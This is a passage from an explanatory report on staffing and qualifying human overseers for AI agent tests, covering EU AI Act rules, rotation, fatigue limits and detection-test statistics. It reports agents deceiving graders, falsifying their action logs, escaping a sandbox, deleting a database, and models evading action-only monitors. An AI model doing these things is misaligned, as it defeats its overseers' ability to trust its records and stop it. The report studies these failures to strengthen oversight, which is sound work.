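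OpenAI does not say whether it had assigned anybody to watch the runs live, how many agents each person was responsible for, what training they had, or how long they had been on duty. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, but the report does not describe weekend staffing. METR's investigation doesn't provide this information, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response. The incident therefore can't show whether better selection, more training or shorter shifts would have helped.

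OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts gives staff 30 minutes from when they are notified to rule out a real problem. The company aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting the behaviour, so the whole process could take an hour. That would have been fast enough in July if somebody had classed the alert as severe.

### When the agent's reasoning shows less

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read it. Reading it would have been very informative in July. OpenAI says its models were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the software that graded them, and METR quotes agents discussing how to fake their records. OpenAI had software to monitor such reasoning, but had used it mainly on coding agents inside the company and was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than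 a day before the break-in.

Overseers can't count on such openness in future. *Loss of Oversight*, published by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues in May 2026, drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, UK AISI had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this was happening. Recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down any reasoning for overseers to read. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when researchers ask them to.

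UK AISI concludes that no other method, including monitoring actions alone, can yet fully replace monitoring a model's visible reasoning. When it told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Because the models were told to escape, this result shows what they can do, not how often they would try it unprompted.

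An overseer should treat alarming reasoning as a strong reason to stop and innocent reasoning as weak evidence that all is well. Training needs to include logs in which the reasoning is missing or misleading, so that people learn to judge the agent by its actions. Reading the command before the explanation may also help. Anthropic hides the agent's own text from its classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and the classifier did worse on one test when it was given both that text and the results of the agent's actions. Nobody appears to have tried the same experiment on people.

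The record of actions can be wrong too. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had made the log misrepresent what they had done. All of these cases were small experiments. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and an overseer would be wise to have a second record that the agent can't reach.

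### Too many agents, moving too fast

Some people conclude that human monitoring of agents is hopeless. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of large agent systems. The volume of agent activity in the July incident supports this concern. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, an average of about ten a minute, and the messages were only a small part of what the agents did.

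The usual reply is that software should read everything and people should handle selected alerts and decide when to stop. On ordinary coding work, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and in the separate set of 52 cases it caught 83% of the actions that went too far. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten are dangerous. At those rates, the classifier would send the overseer about 40 false alarms and 8 real problems, so one alert in six would be real. Without the classifier, the overseer would have to read all 10,000 actions, of which one in a thousand is dangerous. People miss far fewer targets when targets are common, so an overseer using the classifier should catch problems more reliably and have less to read.

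In a test as large as July's, with a million actions, the same error rate would produce 4,000 false alarms, or about 67 hours of work at one minute each. A security test would probably produce many more, because agents that are supposed to attack software look dangerous even when they follow the rules. The company would have to group related alerts, add overseers or run fewer agents at once.

OpenAI's staff had time to act on both alerts: two weeks after the one on 27 June and six days after the one on 5 July. In both cases a tool had picked out a suspicious event from an enormous amount of activity and shown it to people, as the reply recommends, but the test still went on. Filtering alerts solves the problem of volume, but the overseer still has to understand the alert and be willing to stop an expensive run.

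Some harm will always happen too quickly for a person to stop. The agent that deleted a database in nine seconds would have finished before anyone opened an alert, so software has to block such actions before asking a person about them. Auto mode does roughly this. It blocks an action, lets the agent try another way, and calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In a high-stakes test, a single attempt to leave the permitted area would justify calling someone.

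People who see only selected alerts also never see the dangerous actions that the filter misses, about one in six in Anthropic's small test. They may lose the ability to find such actions unaided, as the Polish doctors perhaps did. Reading a random sample of unflagged actions would keep overseers in practice and give the company a rough estimate of how much the filter misses. If one unflagged action in 5,000 is dangerous, an overseer who reads 200 a day will see one about every 25 days.

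## Setting qualifications, rotation and fatigue limits for AI tests

Before a high-stakes test, a company has to decide who is qualified to oversee it, how long each person may watch and when they must go home. European law sets some qualification requirements for overseers, but it probably doesn't cover most of the tests described so far.

### What European law requires

The main requirements of the European Union's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for listed purposes, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products.

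*Article 14* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires companies that develop these systems to design each one so that overseers can understand its limitations, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and bring it to a safe halt. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

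The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The organisations must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because technical standards were late. The regulation also softened a duty that covers all AI systems. Companies must still support their staff's AI literacy but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

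Article 60, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is more relevant here because it covers tests that developers run before a high-risk system goes on sale. It applies only to real-world testing, which means testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 60*, lists the conditions. Overseers must be "suitably qualified in the relevant field" and have the capacity, training and authority needed for the job. The test may last six months and be extended once for six more. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test.

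The developer must also send a test plan to a national regulator. If the regulator doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved, so a test could start even if no official has looked at the overseers' qualifications.

Most tests of AI agents probably fall outside all three articles. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. ExploitGym ran in a sandbox and measured hacking ability, which is not one of the listed purposes, so the Act's rules on overseers probably would not have covered it, even though its agents got out of the sandbox.

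None of these articles sets a pass mark, a maximum length of watch or a limit on hours, so a company that starts from them has to choose its own numbers. OpenAI's 30-minute rule limits how long staff may take to assess an alert, not how long they may watch. AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours, but its advice is for safety drivers.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

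- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or the effects it has. A broken stop button gives only the appearance of this, as does a workplace where managers ignore objections by default.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is severely short of sleep may be unable to, as may someone whose job is so dull that their mind wanders.
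- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, and no other interest outweighs that.

Self-control, epistemic access and causal power roughly match the chain of attending, recognising and acting in time. Fitting intentions are a further condition, because a rested expert with a working stop button may still let a doubtful run continue if their own project depends on the result.

The conditions also help decide who is to blame. In this account, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A company that gives an overseer a broken stop button can't fairly blame the overseer for failing to stop the test. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, cites Madeleine Elish's term for a person in this position, "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs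 the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

Having only token authority may also change how overseers see their job. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, people who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt that they knew less and had less to do with the outcome than people who had a meaningful choice.

Sterz and colleagues reached their conditions by argument, and they acknowledge that considerable research is needed to find out which measures support which condition. They also note that the AI Act has little equivalent to their condition that overseers have fitting intentions. An overseer whose bonus depended on finishing the test could apparently still satisfy Articles 26 and 60.

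To close that gap, Mitchell and colleagues propose that nobody should oversee an agent if they benefit from having its work approved, and that employers should remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. They also recommend compulsory breaks, splitting long or high-stakes watches into shifts for several people, and rotating overseers between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. If an overseer misses a planted error, the employer could respond with a break, a rotation or retraining. These proposals draw on research in other settings and don't specify any hours. Faas and colleagues add that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have suitable intentions.

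### Qualifications and stop authority

The tables below list requirements, based on this material, that an AI company could adopt. Requirements marked "direct" rest on evidence from people overseeing AI agents, those marked "borrowed" rest on evidence from another field, and those marked "judgement" rest mainly on argument.

| Qualification | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | Can explain what sample commands from the coming test would change | Borrowed: job knowledge tests and work samples |
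| Knowledge of the agent | Passes a short check on the agent's tools, its permitted area and the stop controls, repeated when any of them changes | Borrowed: reactor licences and aircraft type ratings |
| Detection test | Catches 29 of 29 planted problems with few false alarms | Direct for the need to test; judgement for the pass mark |
| Independence | Gains nothing from the test's completion or result, and reports to someone outside the project | Judgement |
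| Stopping a run | Has halted a simulated run while an instructor argued against it | Borrowed: crew resource management |

Anthropic's professional testers missed most of the dangerous commands, which is direct evidence for giving candidates a detection test. *Looks Fine to Me* also found that confidence was a poor guide to detection skill, so a company can't rely on asking candidates how good they are.

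The people who know an agent best are usually the ones who built it, so independent overseers usually know it less well. The builders can brief the overseers and answer questions during the run, but someone else should decide whether the run continues. No experiment has compared independent overseers with overseers from the project team. The case for independence rests on the argument about intentions and on examples such as Uber, where the head of operations was also the safety manager.

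Any qualified overseer should have both the authority and the means to halt the run alone, and only someone outside the project should be able to restart it. The crew should test the stop control at the start of each shift and check that the agent has really stopped.

Paperwork can undermine this authority. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may decide not to override it. A company can avoid that bias by asking for the same short note whether the overseer stops the run or lets it continue after an alert.

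### Rotation and handover

| Rotation | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken live monitoring | 30 minutes, or 20 when events come quickly, then at least 10 minutes away from all logs | Borrowed: airport screening |
| Approving requests | A break before the 50th request in a row | Direct, but weak: Anthropic's trial |
| Total live monitoring | 4 hours in an 8-hour shift | Borrowed: Uber's limit after the Tempe crash, which nobody tested |
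| Second watcher | Has a separate screen and stop control, and changes places at a different time from the first | Borrowed: accident investigations |
| Handover | Written note of every open alert; the newcomer reads the raw log before hearing the team's explanation | Direct from one incident (July 2026); borrowed from Three Mile Island |

A serious drawback of the 30-minute limit is that an overseer who has just sat down may not know what the agent was trying to do ten minutes earlier. With two seats, there are 96 such handovers a day. Airport screeners don't have this problem, because each bag is separate. An agent's plan can unfold over hours, so frequent rotation may keep overseers attentive but make it harder for them to recognize what the agent is doing.

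Staggering the changes by 15 minutes would help, because one of the two overseers would always have been watching for at least that long. If overseers still lose track of what is happening, the company should try longer turns and compare how many planted problems people catch.

### Fatigue limits

| Fatigue | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 8 hours scheduled, 10 at most | Borrowed: industrial accident data and the US air traffic controllers' limit |
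| Rest between shifts | 12 hours | Borrowed from controllers for midnight shifts; judgement for the rest |
| Nights | No more than three in a row, then two days off | Borrowed from airline pilots; judgement for the days off |
| Week | Five shifts | Judgement |
| Fitness | A 14-day record of work and sleep before any night or extra shift; anyone may step down without penalty | Borrowed: nuclear waivers and sleep experiments |

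A limit on hours also needs rules for what counts as work. eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours* lets nuclear plants exclude the handover between shifts from work hours, but not handovers during a shift, early arrival for a briefing or time spent waiting for a late colleague. An AI company should count all of these, including the handover between shifts, because the hours counted should reflect how long someone has been working.

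The nuclear rule also does not count up to about 30 minutes of unscheduled telephone help during a rest break. That exception would be a mistake for overseers, because someone who answers a call at 3 a.m. to judge an alert has lost sleep even if the call takes five minutes. Their 12 hours of rest should start again after the call.

The same limits should apply to supervisors and to anyone on call who can approve a restart. Nuclear plants must also review their staff's hours and waivers every year to see whether they employ enough people. A test team could do this after each long run, in time to fix the next rota.

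### Seventeen people or seven

Covering two seats all week takes 2 × 24 × 7 = 336 hours of monitoring. An overseer who monitors for four hours a shift, five shifts a week, covers 20 of those hours, so the company needs 336 ÷ 20 = 16.8, rounded up to 17 people. If its only limit were the nuclear industry's 54-hour weekly average, it would need 336 ÷ 54 = 6.2, rounded up to 7 people.

| | Hours at the log per person each week | People |
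|---|---|---|
| Four people share two seats (30 minutes on, 30 off) | 20 | 17 |
| Three people share two seats (30 minutes on, 15 off) | about 27 | 13 |
| Nobody shares a seat, 54-hour average | 48 | 7 |

With seven people, each would work four 12-hour shifts a week and spend all of that time at the log. Nobody would be free to relieve them, so a toilet break would leave a seat empty. If one person resigned, the other six would have to average 56 hours a week, which is over the limit. Seven people are therefore enough to comply with the limit on hours, but too few to watch the log well.

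The ten extra people allow breaks, shorter shifts and some cover for illness. They also add about 340 paid hours a week away from the live log, which staff could use to review old records, practise on recorded failures and write new planted problems. Even a team of 17 has little slack. If staff are away 15% of the time for holidays, illness and training, the company needs 20 people under the first arrangement and 8 under the last.

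The larger team needs about twice as many paid hours, 680 a week compared with 336. It also increases seat changes from 4 a day to 96 and gives each person less practice at the log. The company must find 17 people who can pass the detection test, so it can't be as selective. Being less selective reduces the share of competent hires only modestly if the hiring test is a weak predictor of competence. With 70 applicants, half of them competent, and a test validity of .30, about 71% of the top 7 would be competent, compared with 66% of the top 17.

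Nobody has measured how many more problems the team of 17 would catch. The airport and accident data suggest that it would do better than people working 12 unbroken hours, but they provide little evidence on whether 17 people would do better than 13. The four-hour cap is the only reason to add the extra four people, and it is one of the least tested items in the specification. A company with a tight budget should therefore drop the cap before it cuts the breaks.

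A test that lasts up to five days needs only 12 people, each monitoring for four hours a day, because nobody has to cover days off.

### Why the pass mark is 29 out of 29

A candidate who catches every problem in a short test may have been lucky. If someone's true detection rate is p, their chance of catching all of n independent problems is pⁿ. Someone with a true rate of 90% has a 5.2% chance of catching all of 28 problems and a 4.7% chance of catching all of 29. A test therefore needs at least 29 problems for a perfect score to show, with 95% confidence, that the candidate's true rate is above 90%.

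Many good candidates would fail this standard. Someone with a true rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of passing. A longer test that allows a miss or two screens out weak candidates just as well while passing more strong ones.

| Planted problems | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 90% | At 95% | At 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 77% |
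| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 88% |

Retakes weaken the standard, because a candidate with a true rate of 90% who can take three new versions of the 29-item test has about a 13% chance of passing at least one. The company should therefore require more training before a second attempt, as the NRC does for reactor operators.

The calculation also assumes the problems are independent, but 29 versions of the same credential theft provide little more information than one. Varying the problems helps, but it leaves few of each kind. A candidate who catches all six examples of sabotage in a test has shown only that their detection rate for sabotage is above about 61%.

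The test also needs a limit on false alarms. If it includes 300 harmless actions, a candidate who flags no more than 8 of them has shown, again with 95% confidence, that their false-alarm rate is below 5%. At one action a minute, the whole test would take about five and a half hours, or 11 half-hour sittings.

Even then, about one action in 11 would be a problem, so people will probably catch a smaller share on a quiet night, when problems are rarer. The company can measure this by planting problems during ordinary shifts. At one per shift, an overseer would face 29 in about six weeks. The company can use the same problem for several people as long as they don't discuss it. Someone who catches 95% of planted problems will still miss about one every four weeks, so a single miss should lead to a break and a conversation about what happened. Repeated misses, especially of the same kind, are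 a reason for retraining.

### Cost, surveillance, scarce experts and false reassurance

Seventeen overseers could cost more than some tests are worth. A company can cut the number without lengthening anyone's watch by running the agent only in working hours. Staffing two seats for eight hours a day, five days a week, takes 80 hours of monitoring, or four people. An agent in a sandbox can usually be paused overnight, but a run that would have taken one week then takes about four. Pausing also won't work if the test is meant to show how an agent behaves over several uninterrupted days. In that case the company has to pay for overnight monitoring, shorten the test or accept weaker oversight.

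Planted problems and records of response times are also a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both but warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start working for the measure instead of the goal. An overseer who knows that managers track reading time can leave a command on the screen for 20 seconds without reading it. Planted problems are harder to game, and they reduce the need to film people's faces or track their eyes.

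A company can make this monitoring less intrusive by telling overseers what it records, deleting the data after a fixed period and keeping it out of decisions about pay. But it can't promise that the data will never affect anyone's job, because the point of measuring detection is to take people off duty when they miss too many problems. Overseers should know this before they accept the role, and should be able to challenge a planted problem they think was unfair.

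There may also be too few experts to fill the seats. Someone who can follow an agent's attack on a piece of software could usually do security research instead. Pairing each specialist with a trained generalist would reduce the number of specialists needed from 17 to 9. This works only if the generalist is willing to stop a run when the specialist says everything is fine. If a company can't find even nine specialists, it should run fewer tests at once rather than lower the pass mark.

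False reassurance is harder to prevent. TechDispatch warns that both the organisations that use automated systems and the people affected by them may assume that a human operator will catch any anomaly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, describes companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Companies could come to use overseers' certificates in the same way.

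The detection test at least gives managers a number to check their optimism against. An overseer who catches 90% of problems has only a 35% chance of catching all of ten independent ones. The company should report that figure with the test results, together with the false-alarm rate and the kinds of problem it planted. It should also design the sandbox as if nobody were watching. Setting the agent's permissions before anyone knows who will be on duty would help, because nobody could then justify wider access by pointing to a well-qualified crew.
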